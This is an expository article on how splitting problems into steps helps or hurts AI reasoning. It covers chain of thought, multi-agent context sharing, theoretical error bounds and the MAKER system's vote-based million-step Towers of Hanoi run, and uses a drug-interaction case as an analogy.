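# Task decomposition and global reasoning in AI: what single steps gain and what they lose

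## What it means to split a problem into steps

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller problems and combining their answers to solve the whole. The practice is much older than computing. A mathematician proves a theorem by way of lemmas, and a builder gives the wiring to one contractor and the plumbing to another. In artificial intelligence, it is now a standard way to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one small piece at a time. A model may write out its reasoning in steps before it answers, or software may divide a job among several copies of a model. Researchers working on factored cognition ask whether difficult thinking in general could be divided among many people or models who each see only a small part.

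Splitting a problem into steps helps because a small question is easier to answer than a large one and easier for someone else to check. The drawback is less obvious, which is that each small answer can be right while the overall answer is wrong, because what mattered was how the parts relate to each other.

### Splitting, solving, merging

In every decomposition, someone splits the problem, workers solve the parts, and someone merges the results. A *worker* does one *step* and may be a person or a single call to a language model. A step is the smallest piece of work that is assigned, answered or checked on its own.

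Either a human designer or the model can split the problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe both approaches in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of methods that use extra computation on each answer. Some designers fix the list of steps in advance; one system takes every piece of software through design, coding, code completion, review and testing. With a fixed list, the model doesn't need to plan, and the designer can add a check where models tend to fail. But every input goes through the same steps, even if it needs different ones. In least-to-most prompting, the model first writes a series of simpler questions for the particular problem and then answers them. This adapts the steps to the problem, but the model may leave out a necessary question or add a useless one, and an omission is unlikely to be noticed in later steps. Many systems combine the two approaches, with the designer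 fixing an outline (find documents, then write the answer) and the model splitting each item further. Whoever splits the problem must also choose the *granularity*, or how fine the pieces are.

*Merging* means combining the workers' answers. It can be as simple as adding up a column of figures, but for a report or a computer program, somebody has to compare the parts and resolve the contradictions. Branch-Solve-Merge, one of the methods in the survey, has a separate stage in which a model combines the partial solutions into one output. Voting, in which a model answers the same question, say, twenty times and the most common answer wins, selects among complete answers and cannot combine partial ones. In *AdaptOrch* (2026), a design for coordinating several models, a lead agent splits the task, assigns the pieces, monitors the work and reconciles inconsistent results. (An agent is a model that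 acts through software tools, over many turns, towards a goal.) The lead agent receives the whole task, but it receives only the workers' reports of the work itself.

### Shared and isolated context

The kind of mistake a system makes depends a good deal on what information each worker has. A language model can use only what it learned in training and its *context*, the text it is given. The maximum length of this text is called the context window. A worker with *shared context* has the whole problem and the earlier steps, while one with *isolated context* has only its own step and whatever was passed along with it.

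*Chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and it works in shared context. When the model writes the seventh line, the question and the first six lines are still there. Yang and colleagues describe this as implicit decomposition, because the model never lists its sub-questions; it simply starts on the solution. Workers that run in parallel usually work in isolation. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) gives the coding tool Claude Code as an example, where each subagent, or subordinate worker, has a context window of its own. The notation of *AdaptOrch*, slightly simplified, makes the difference exact. A worker in a parallel arrangement produces

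$$\text{output}_i = A_i(d_i,\; g)$$

where $A_i$ is the worker, $d_i$ the description of its sub-question and $g$ a little background that all the workers have in common. A worker in a sequence produces

$$\text{output}_i = A_i(d_i,\; g,\; \text{outputs of the steps before } i)$$

In the parallel formula, workers cannot influence each other because none of them receives another's output. In practice, the sequential version trims earlier outputs when they no longer fit the context window, so a worker late in the sequence may also miss something.

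When steps are done in sequence, later steps build on earlier errors, so a wrong third line becomes a premise of the fourth. Isolated workers don't pass errors to each other in this way, but their answers may be incompatible. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), an essay from the coding-agent company Cognition, gives the hypothetical example of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird. One worker is assigned the moving background with its green pipes, and another is assigned the bird. The first builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final worker has to combine them. Sending both workers the full original task removes the misunderstanding, but the bird and background may still have clashing visual styles, because each worker has to make choices that the task left open and can't see what the other chose. In June 2025,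 Yan advised using one agent with one continuous context unless there was a strong reason to do otherwise.

Ten months later, Yan had qualified it in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Models make worse decisions as their context fills up, and he reports that a second agent, reviewing the code of Cognition's agent Devin, finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review worked best when the reviewer shared no context with the author beforehand. These are a company's figures about its own product, with no published comparison, but his explanation is plausible that a reviewer without hours of false starts in its context looks at the code itself. *AOrchestra* (2026), which describes another system for coordinating agents, tests this more directly on fifty tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Workers scored highest when given a selection of the relevant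 history. Those given only their instruction lacked clues from earlier steps, while those given the whole history had to cope with irrelevant material. Fifty tasks are few, and the winning arrangement was the team's own. If the result holds, though, somebody has to decide what is relevant to each part, which requires a view of the whole.

### What makes a part a subproblem

If workers are to see only a little of a problem, it has to be split into pieces they can work on alone. Rafael Harth's essay sequence *Factored Cognition* distinguishes a subproblem from "a part of a large problem" by the length of the solution, meaning the information about the piece that the rest of the work needs. A chess player who thinks for an hour about her next move may end up with interrelated ideas about many moves, which she could hardly summarise for a colleague. If she instead examines one bishop move and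 discovers that it loses, the colleague needs only that verdict, even if the examination was long.

Harth calls this hiding complexity and compares it to software design. Suppose a company divides a 900,000-line program equally among three teams. If each team can treat the other two parts as short interfaces, which specify what goes in and what comes out, its job is only slightly harder than a standalone project of 300,000 lines. Real projects seldom divide so well. Finding the division is part of the work, and it often requires thinking about the whole project for a long time. Hiding complexity can also hide useful information. For example, a team that builds the Android version of an app without looking at the iPhone version has to design every screen again.

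The length of an intermediate answer is only a rough measure of whether a step is a real subproblem. If a task is to compute two long strings of digits and combine them digit by digit, the intermediate answers are long but still easy to use, because the rule for combining them is simple. A step is a subproblem, rather than a fragment, if the next worker can use its answer without knowing how anyone reached it.

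Not every problem has such parts. In the classic account, *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. He argues that many such systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are strong, while those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way.

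His example is a building with perfect outside insulation, good insulation between the rooms, and poor partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have evened out, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ for each degree of difference. In a table of these rates with the cubicles grouped by room, the large values all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and the rest are smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$. Once the temperature within each room has settled, a single thermometer in each is enough to predict the rest. Its reading replaces a dozen others and is a short answer in Harth's sense, which is possible because the walls between the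 rooms insulate well.

The entries outside the blocks correspond to *cross-part dependence*, the degree to which the right answer to one part depends on what is in the others. Simon admits that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have the block pattern, but he holds that it is common in nature. He generalises it into the "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. He leaves open how far the world is like this and how far people just fail to notice the systems that are not. He also saw that an outline of a complex object can show relations among the main parts and relations inside each part, but not a relation between a detail of one part and a detail of another. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary, adds non-linear causation as a difficulty. When effects are out of proportion to their causes, a link that looks negligible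 may decide the outcome.

Where the pattern does hold, small steps are easier to do, because the worker has less to keep in mind, and easier to check and repair. To illustrate checking, Simon imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search takes fifty billion billion attempts on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. The clicks help this much only because the right setting of one dial does not depend on the other nine. To illustrate repair, he describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each part, Tempus finishes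 a watch in 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes a subassembly in nine of every ten. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. The true figure is nearer two thousand, because Simon counts five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts when most of them run to ten, but Hora is still much faster.

### Three correct prescriptions

*Global reasoning* is reasoning whose conclusion depends on many parts of a problem considered together. A well-documented drug interaction shows what can happen without it. A 78-year-old woman has high blood pressure, swollen legs and a painful knee. Her family doctor prescribes an ACE inhibitor for the blood pressure. A heart specialist prescribes a diuretic, which makes the body shed water, to reduce the swelling. An orthopaedic clinic prescribes an anti-inflammatory painkiller for the knee. Each drug is a reasonable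 treatment for its complaint, but the combination, which doctors call the "triple whammy", can injure her kidneys.

The kidney filters blood under pressure, through tiny filters that each have one vessel leading in and another leading out. *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026) explains how the drugs combine. The anti-inflammatory painkiller stops the vessel leading in from widening, the ACE inhibitor widens the vessel leading out, and the diuretic reduces the volume of fluid in the circulation. All three lower the pressure in the filter. In *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025) followed 41,904 Japanese patients who were already taking a diuretic and a drug from the wider class that includes ACE inhibitors when they started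 on an anti-inflammatory. Acute kidney injury occurred at a rate of 20.0 per 1,000 person-years, against 9.6 in patients on the first two drugs alone, a ratio of 2.08. The absolute risk is small, with 54 cases over a typical follow-up of a week.

Researchers disagree about which drugs carry the risk of kidney injury. Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, studied 487,372 British patients on blood-pressure drugs. According to the summary in I.M. Matters (2013), taking a painkiller with one such drug did not raise the rate of kidney injury, but taking it with two did. The 2026 study, which compared 92,880 patients with themselves at different times, suggests that the combination of diuretic and painkiller matters most, since the rate on all three drugs was practically the same as on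 those two (a ratio of 1.01). Compared with periods without any of the drugs, the rate was 9.89 times as high on diuretics alone and 3.32 times as high on painkillers alone. Illness may explain part of this, since doctors prescribe diuretics when a patient is getting worse, and comparing patients with themselves removes only the differences that stay constant. Still, it would be wrong to call the drugs harmless when taken alone. Each clinician can look up the risk of the drug he or she prescribes, but the prescription does not show the patient's other drugs, and whoever prescribes the painkiller needs to know at least about the diuretic.

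The painkiller is a *narrow answer* because it answers the sub-question (what will relieve this knee?) but fails the task that the sub-question came from (what should this patient take?). The health service split the patient by complaint, the clinicians worked in isolated context, and the merging only added a third line to a list. A pharmacist with the whole list could merge properly, but *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* (Maese, Ito and colleagues, 2026) puts awareness of the combination among pharmacists at only about 30%. The paper also describes tablets that combine a diuretic with a relative of the ACE inhibitor. Over three years, some 386,000 patients in Japan received the most common of these, and adding a painkiller to any such tablet completes the triple. If the family doctor's letter mentions one tablet for blood pressure, the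 orthopaedic clinic has an accurate answer that it can use without further inquiry but that omits the diuretic.

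## Why a chain of small steps can solve what one jump cannot

Each of the three clinicians lacked information that the others had. A language model writing a chain of thought has the whole question from the start, and writing gives it no new information about the world. But models often answer better when they write intermediate steps first. Researchers have several explanations for this, which also suggest when the steps should fail to help.

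### Choosing among ten thousand answers

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats answering a question as picking one of $N$ possible answers. A model that answers immediately makes a single choice among all $N$, while one that writes steps first makes a series of smaller choices, much as a post office sorts a letter by region, then town, then street.

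To estimate how often a model will choose wrongly, picture every question as a point in a space, with similar questions close together. The number of dimensions, $d$, is the *intrinsic dimension* of the input, roughly the number of independent ways in which questions differ. The model has learned from $D$ examples, the same number for each answer. A longer list of answers does damage in two ways. There are fewer examples of each answer, so a new question lies further from the nearest example with the same answer, and this distance grows as $N^{1/d}$. The regions that belong to different answers also crowd together, so the model has to switch from one answer to another over a shorter distance, which contributes a second factor of $N^{1/d}$. Multiplying the two gives a bound on the error of a single jump:

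$$E_{\text{jump}} \le c\,N^{2/d}\,D^{-1/d}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Now suppose that the model takes $n$ steps and chooses among $m$ options at each, so that $N = m^n$. The chance of going wrong somewhere is at most the sum of the chances at each step:

$$E_{\text{chain}} \le c\,n\,m^{2/d}\,D^{-1/d}$$

In this example, $d = 4$ and $N = 10{,}000$. Both bounds contain the factor $c\,D^{-1/d}$, so we can leave it out when comparing them, which gives results in relative units rather than percentages. The exponent $2/d$ is one half, so each choice contributes the square root of its number of options to the bound.

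| Route to one of 10,000 answers | Calculation | Relative error bound |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | √10,000 | 100 |
| Two choices among 100 | 2 × √100 | 20 |
| Four choices among 10 | 4 × √10 | 12.6 |
| About 13.3 choices between 2 | 13.3 × √2 | 18.8 |

Four ten-way steps cut the bound to about an eighth. Two-way steps give some of that gain back, because a choice between two options is less than half as costly as a choice among ten (1.4 against 3.2), but the chain needs more than three times as many of them. (Nobody can take 13.3 steps, of course. With fourteen, the figure is 19.8.)

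We can find the best number of options per step, $m$, with calculus. Since $n = \ln N / \ln m$, the bound for a chain is $(\ln N/\ln m)\,m^{2/d}$. With $x = m^{2/d}$, this becomes $(2\ln N/d)\cdot(x/\ln x)$, which is smallest when $x = e$, so the best $m$ is $e^{d/2}$. For $d = 4$, that is about 7.4 options per step and a bound of 12.5, which the ten-way steps nearly reach. At the best $m$, the bound grows only with the logarithm of $N$. If the list grows from ten thousand answers to a million, the bound rises from 100 to 1,000 for one jump and from 12.5 to 18.8 for the best chain.

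For a given number of steps, the choices should also be equal in size. A choice among a thousand options followed by one among ten gives a total of 34.8, compared with 20 for two choices among a hundred options each, so a chain that keeps one large leap loses much of its advantage. Splitting does harm on small problems. With four possible answers, replacing one jump with two two-way steps raises the total from 2 to 2.8.

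A model may also write more steps than it needs, so that several routes lead to the same answer. Nadgir and colleagues call this "thinking". Making the chain $r$ times as long reduces the number of options that really differ at each step from $m$ to $m^{1/r}$. For example, stretching a chain of two steps with 100 options each to four steps lowers the bound from 20 to 12.6. The bound then rises to 14.2 at eight steps and 21.3 at sixteen, which is worse than the original two steps. The best length is $(2/d)\ln N$, here about 4.6 steps.

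### What the calculation assumes

All of these figures are upper limits, and the actual errors can be much lower. Nadgir and colleagues nevertheless treat the upper limit for the jump as its actual error when they compare it with the chain. They also assume that the model's output changes no more abruptly than it has to, that each question has exactly one correct answer, that all answers are equally common and, in the basic version, that no two chains end in the same answer. They assume that the dimension $d$ stays the same from step to step, which they found roughly true of one model, Qwen3-32B, on school mathematics problems. Finally, they assume that each small choice has as many training examples as the single large one. This is plausible for arithmetic, where many different sums involve carrying a digit in the same way, but less so for an unusual legal argument.

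The team tested the power law on photographs. They sorted a hundred image categories into varying numbers of groups, and a classifier's error rose roughly as the number of groups to the power 0.31. This implies a $d$ of about 6.5, whereas an earlier estimate for such images was 15 ± 5, so the law's general shape has better support than its exponent. The error rose this way only when the groups were meaningful, and with random groups it hardly changed with their number. To say whether a photograph of a whale belongs to an arbitrary set of whales, buses and tulips, a model practically has to recognise the whale first. A step makes a problem easier only if its options divide the possibilities by differences visible in the input.

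The evidence for language models is looser. Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 mathematics problems with five different instructions, ranging from showing only the important steps to checking every step twice. The models mostly made the fewest errors when their reasoning was of intermediate length, though the hardest competition problems showed no clear best length. The instructions changed the content of the reasoning as well as its length, and the paper does not claim to have proved that a best length exists. Its account also leaves out tasks such as creative writing, where the hard part is thinking of a good next step rather than choosing among a few plausible ones.

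### Facts learned in separate places

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, traced the benefit of steps to a model's training data. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France gives the capital, and its page on Paris gives the climate, but few pages mention France and the climate of its capital together. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can use two associations it has learned well instead of one that rarely appeared in its training data.

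In symbols, a model that knows $A$ and wants $C$ can go through an intermediate fact $B$:

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The formula is exact only if $A$ provides no further information about $C$ once $B$ is known. For example, if you know the city is Paris, also knowing the country is France doesn't help you predict the weather. If $A$ also affects $C$ by some other route, a worker who receives only $B$ will miss that effect. A chain of thought is safer here because $A$ is still in the context when the model writes $C$.

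Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps help in a simple case, where variables form a line and the training data only ever show neighbours together. The ideal learner in their theorem has never seen two more distant variables together, so when it estimates one directly from the other, it gives every possible value equal probability. If it works through the variables in between, its estimate is a blend of the true probabilities and that uniform guess, so it is closer to the truth.

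They then trained small language models from scratch on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. In one version, each training sample contained a cluster of variables that were close together in the network of influences. In a second, each sample contained nearly all the variables. In a third, the clusters were unrelated to which variables influenced which. In all three versions, the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample, and the models were tested on estimating one from the other.

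Writing intermediate variables first improved the estimates substantially only when the clusters matched the influences. The steps helped even when the model chose the intermediate variables itself, but not when the researchers made it use irrelevant ones. Steps gave no real advantage when the training samples had shown nearly all the variables, and with mismatched clusters the models had no reliable links to chain together. For related pairs that had appeared together in training, the models trained on matching clusters were nearly perfect without any steps. A model that saw all the variables, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well in one jump as a model trained on matching clusters did with steps.

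This explanation and the later one cover different cases. Every variable in these worlds had only two values, so a shorter list of options cannot explain the gain. The classification argument applies even when the model has seen all the relevant facts side by side, if the list of possible answers is long. Under both explanations, a step helps when the model can already do it reliably. The experiments used small models and simple true-or-false worlds, and Prystawski and colleagues caution that their results apply less to prompts that contain worked examples.

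### Answers that depend on everything at once

A question can also be hard to answer in a single jump because no small part of the input gives any information about the answer. One example is whether the number of ones among the first thirty digits of a sixty-digit binary string is odd or even. Someone who has read twenty-nine of those thirty digits still has to guess. Mathematicians call this a parity problem, and it is an extreme case of cross-part dependence.

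In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues measure this property by a task's *globality degree*. This is the smallest number of input items one must look at together to do noticeably better than chance, when one also knows how often each item occurs in the input. For the parity problem above, it is thirty. The researchers conjecture that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can efficiently begin to learn a task from scratch only if the task's globality degree stays fixed as the input grows. They call this limit the "globality barrier".

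Their main test is a puzzle about loops. The input lists the links between $2n$ points, which form either one large loop or two separate loops of $n$ points each, and the task is to decide whether two given points are connected. Any $n-1$ of the links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. A transformer with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) failed to learn the puzzle for $n = 7$ or more within 100,000 rounds of training, and the training required rose roughly exponentially with $n$ for larger networks too. On a similar task with randomly drawn links, a transformer soon passed 80% accuracy, but apparently by using shortcuts, such as counting each point's links, instead of tracing connections.

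The conjecture has not been proven in full, but the paper proves the negative half for a variant of the loop puzzle, under technical assumptions about the network and its training. The conjecture concerns what a network can learn, rather than what it could compute with ideal settings. On what a network could compute, Yang and colleagues note that intermediate text widens the range of problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve.

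Written intermediate steps, which the paper calls a *scratchpad*, remove the barrier for both tasks. For parity, the model keeps a running result. If the digits are coded as $+1$ and $-1$ and called $x_1, x_2, \dots$, then parity is their product, and the steps are

$$y_1 = x_1,\qquad y_i = y_{i-1}\,x_i$$

Each step requires only the last result and the next digit, yet the final result depends on all thirty digits. For the loop puzzle, the model starts at one point and writes down each next point until it reaches the target or returns to the start. This lowers the globality degree to three, and transformers learn the puzzle easily. Entirely local steps can therefore produce global reasoning, as long as each one passes on everything that later steps will need.

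However, Abbe and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, a network given room to write intermediate steps, but not trained on what to write, still fails on the loop variant. Training on worked steps can also fall short. A model that had learned to trace paths of six links failed on paths of twelve, apparently because it had learned the length of the solution along with the method. Hiding all the earlier steps except the most recent solved this problem. Each step then used only the question and the current state, which together held all the information needed. Models trained this way could trace the longer paths. They could also add 18-digit numbers after practising on numbers of up to 10 digits, and a version with a less natural input format went from 4 digits to 26.

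Since then, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before answering. Unlike the networks in the theorem, which start from scratch, these models have already learned from a great deal of human writing, including worked solutions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then builds on that. According to earlier research that Nadgir and colleagues cite, it can also move the length of the reasoning towards an intermediate optimum. The globality barrier thus explains why some tasks need steps, but it doesn't show that a modern model cannot find those steps itself.

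### Where written reasoning adds nothing or does harm

If steps help by breaking up a long list of options or by carrying a running result, they should help most in mathematics and least where there is nothing to calculate. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found this pattern in 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad examination of academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response.

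They also tested which part of the work benefits. For mathematics problems, a model wrote a plan as a short computer program, then either answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to software to run. On many of the tests, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Most of it came from carrying out the plan and keeping track of the intermediate results, which the software usually did better than the model. Chain of thought gave no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several facts. This result fits less well with the France example, although the test doesn't show which of those facts appeared together in the models' training data.

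These were models from 2024 or earlier, prompted to reason rather than trained for it, so the averages are weak evidence about current reasoning models. Besides adding nothing on some kinds of question, steps can make answers worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in psychology, giving models versions of six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate. They report that chain of thought lowered performance in learning statistical patterns from examples, in visual recognition and in classifying items by a pattern that has exceptions.

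*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first of these, which uses an artificial grammar. Participants see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings fit. People who rely on a general impression tend to do better than those who try to work out the rules. One plausible reason is that the impression draws on many weak regularities at once, while a written rule captures one or two of them. If so, working in steps discards part of what the answer depends on, whereas with parity a single running result holds everything needed. Overriding an impression can still help, since the same paper reports, as its title indicates, that reasoning reduces some of the social bias that models absorb from text.

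The human evidence for the visual case is less settled than it once looked. Describing a face in words seems to interfere with recognising it, but how much depends on when people describe it. In the original experiments, people who described a face after seeing it on video were 22 to 25 percentage points less likely to identify it correctly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts a replication by 31 laboratories in which the loss was close to the original size with the original timing, but only 4 points when people described the face right after the video.

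Newer models still have this problem. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, finds that extended thinking helps when a model must look past the literal wording to what a speaker wants. But on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, a model sometimes starts with the right idea and then reasons its way to a wrong answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests large reasoning models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, and finds that longer deliberation is associated with failure. Capping the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra text caused some of them and that the association isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. The models also tended to start from one of the offered answers and justify it, and they did better when they had to reach a conclusion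 before comparing it with the options.

When a model works with tools, a mistaken chain of thought can stop it from gathering information. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a coordinating model, after thinking, did a calculation without running code and got it wrong, although it had correctly run the code when it didn't think first. In another case, it treated an online document as inaccessible and never searched for it. It also rewrote a neutral search query to confirm an assumption it had already made. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often thinking hurts overall.

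*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for a marginal gain, and some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. Long answers can also be shallow. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), found that wrong answers contained 225% more text than correct ones and 418% more switches between lines of thought. Hard problems may cause both the errors and the switching, so these figures don't show that a shorter answer would have been right.

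There is no agreed explanation for the fall in accuracy. Wu and colleagues (2026), as summarized in *The Deterministic Horizon*, attribute it to errors that accumulate from step to step, at a rate that depends on how hard the steps are, and find that more capable models do best with shorter chains. Nadgir and colleagues reach the same relation with a different argument. A more capable model captures more of the dimensions of the input, and the best number of steps, $(2/d)\ln N$, falls as $d$ rises. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the fall in accuracy to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. If that is right, even a chain of easy steps may go wrong once it is long enough, and smaller steps would help only if the model also had less text to keep track of.

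## How small steps keep long tasks free of errors

A single mistake can ruin the result of a long chain of steps, even when a model never loses track of earlier text. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of completing $s$ steps without a mistake is $p^s$. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake.

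The same formula gives the length of task the model has an even chance of finishing. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, the model could make only about one error in 1.4 million steps. A less accurate model can still finish long tasks if the system catches and fixes each error before the next step builds on it. Computers already depend on this kind of correction. Memory chips and networks regularly corrupt single bits, and error-correcting codes repair them.

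### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied error correction to language models. The researchers, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for the 20 disks MAKER had to move.

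MAKER makes a separate model call for each move. Each call, or worker, receives only the rules, a procedure for choosing the move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next worker. Like the running result in the parity problem, the position holds everything from the past that still matters.

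For each move, the software collects several independent answers and accepts one when it leads every other answer by $k$ votes. Before counting, it discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format. Early trials had suggested that such answers contained errors more often, because the model's reasoning had gone wrong early on. In one long response, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It therefore listed three legal moves where the procedure should have left only one, and it kept rechecking them until it reached the length limit.

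### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that each vote goes to the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise to one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and switch every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. It has $k$ more wrong votes and $k$ fewer right ones, so its probability is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times that of the original. Every losing sequence pairs with a winning one in this way, which gives

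$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1, and requiring a lead of three raises them to 99³, or 970,299, to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, that still means about 1.08 mistakes on average and only a 34% chance of none. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a flawless run to 99%.

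| Lead required ($k$) | Flawless run at 99% per step | Flawless run at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

The extra reliability takes few extra votes. Reaching a lead of $k$ takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, so at 99% accuracy per step, increasing the lead from three to four raises the average from 3.06 votes to 4.08. Each vote added to the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability, so the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

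Voting also explains why MAKER asks for one move at a time. Votes count together only if the answers match exactly, and longer answers have more places to differ. If each call covers $m$ moves, the chance that all of them are right is $p^m$. For the same voting lead, the cost per move then rises by a factor of $1/p^{m-1}$. When $p$ is 99%, this factor is 2.7 for calls of a hundred moves and about 23,000 for calls of a thousand. By this argument the smallest steps are always best, whereas the classification argument of Nadgir and colleagues favoured steps of moderate size. But it assumes that the price of a call is proportional to the number of moves in it, which leaves out the instructions that every worker has to read again.

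### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often different models got single moves wrong. The error rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew, and small models did about as well as reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, but the team chose the small, non-reasoning gpt-4.1-mini because it was much cheaper per call. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost even less, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

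About one in a thousand short responses from gpt-4.1-mini was wrong, compared with about one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one). The team set the limit at 750 tokens and the required lead at three votes, so the run needed more than three million calls. Even one of the shortest responses had 256 tokens, which suggests a total of at least 800 million tokens for a puzzle that a short conventional program can solve.

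MAKER made every move correctly. One successful run can't establish a success rate, but it is consistent with the 99.9% in the table. Most moves needed only the first three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that.

One move, however, took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one list began with 14 and ended with 2. In the wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and concluded that disk 13 could go on it. Two groups of wrong answers chose this move but recorded the resulting position differently. MAKER counts votes for the move and the position together, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

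### What the run depended on

The prompt gave every worker much of the solution in the form of a two-part procedure. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the worker moves disk 1 one peg clockwise; if it did, the worker makes the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. Following this procedure requires no planning, only reading three lists, comparing the top disks and copying out the new position correctly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their experiment as a test of execution rather than insight, though they add that models often suggest the same procedure without being given it.

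In a preliminary experiment, a model also did the splitting. It split a multiplication into two smaller problems and a rule for combining them, then split those problems in turn, with votes on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, which was better than a single call to the model. But schoolchildren learn how to split up a long multiplication, so the experiment gives little evidence about problems with no known way to split them.

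The puzzle also has an unusually small state. The positions of the twenty disks and the previous move determine every later move, however long the game has lasted. A worker on a large software project would need to know far more about earlier decisions.

Voting works only if the right answer is the model's most likely answer, because more votes make the system more likely to choose whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and if it must lead by ten, less than 2% of the time.

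An average error rate can hide steps that a model always gets wrong. A model with a 1% chance of error on every step is 99% accurate, and so is a model that always gets ninety-nine steps right and the hundredth wrong, but voting can correct only the first model's errors. The team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on a sample of 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times, so its errors looked mostly independent. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more than the one or two times expected from independent errors. Throwing out badly formatted answers removed some of these cases.

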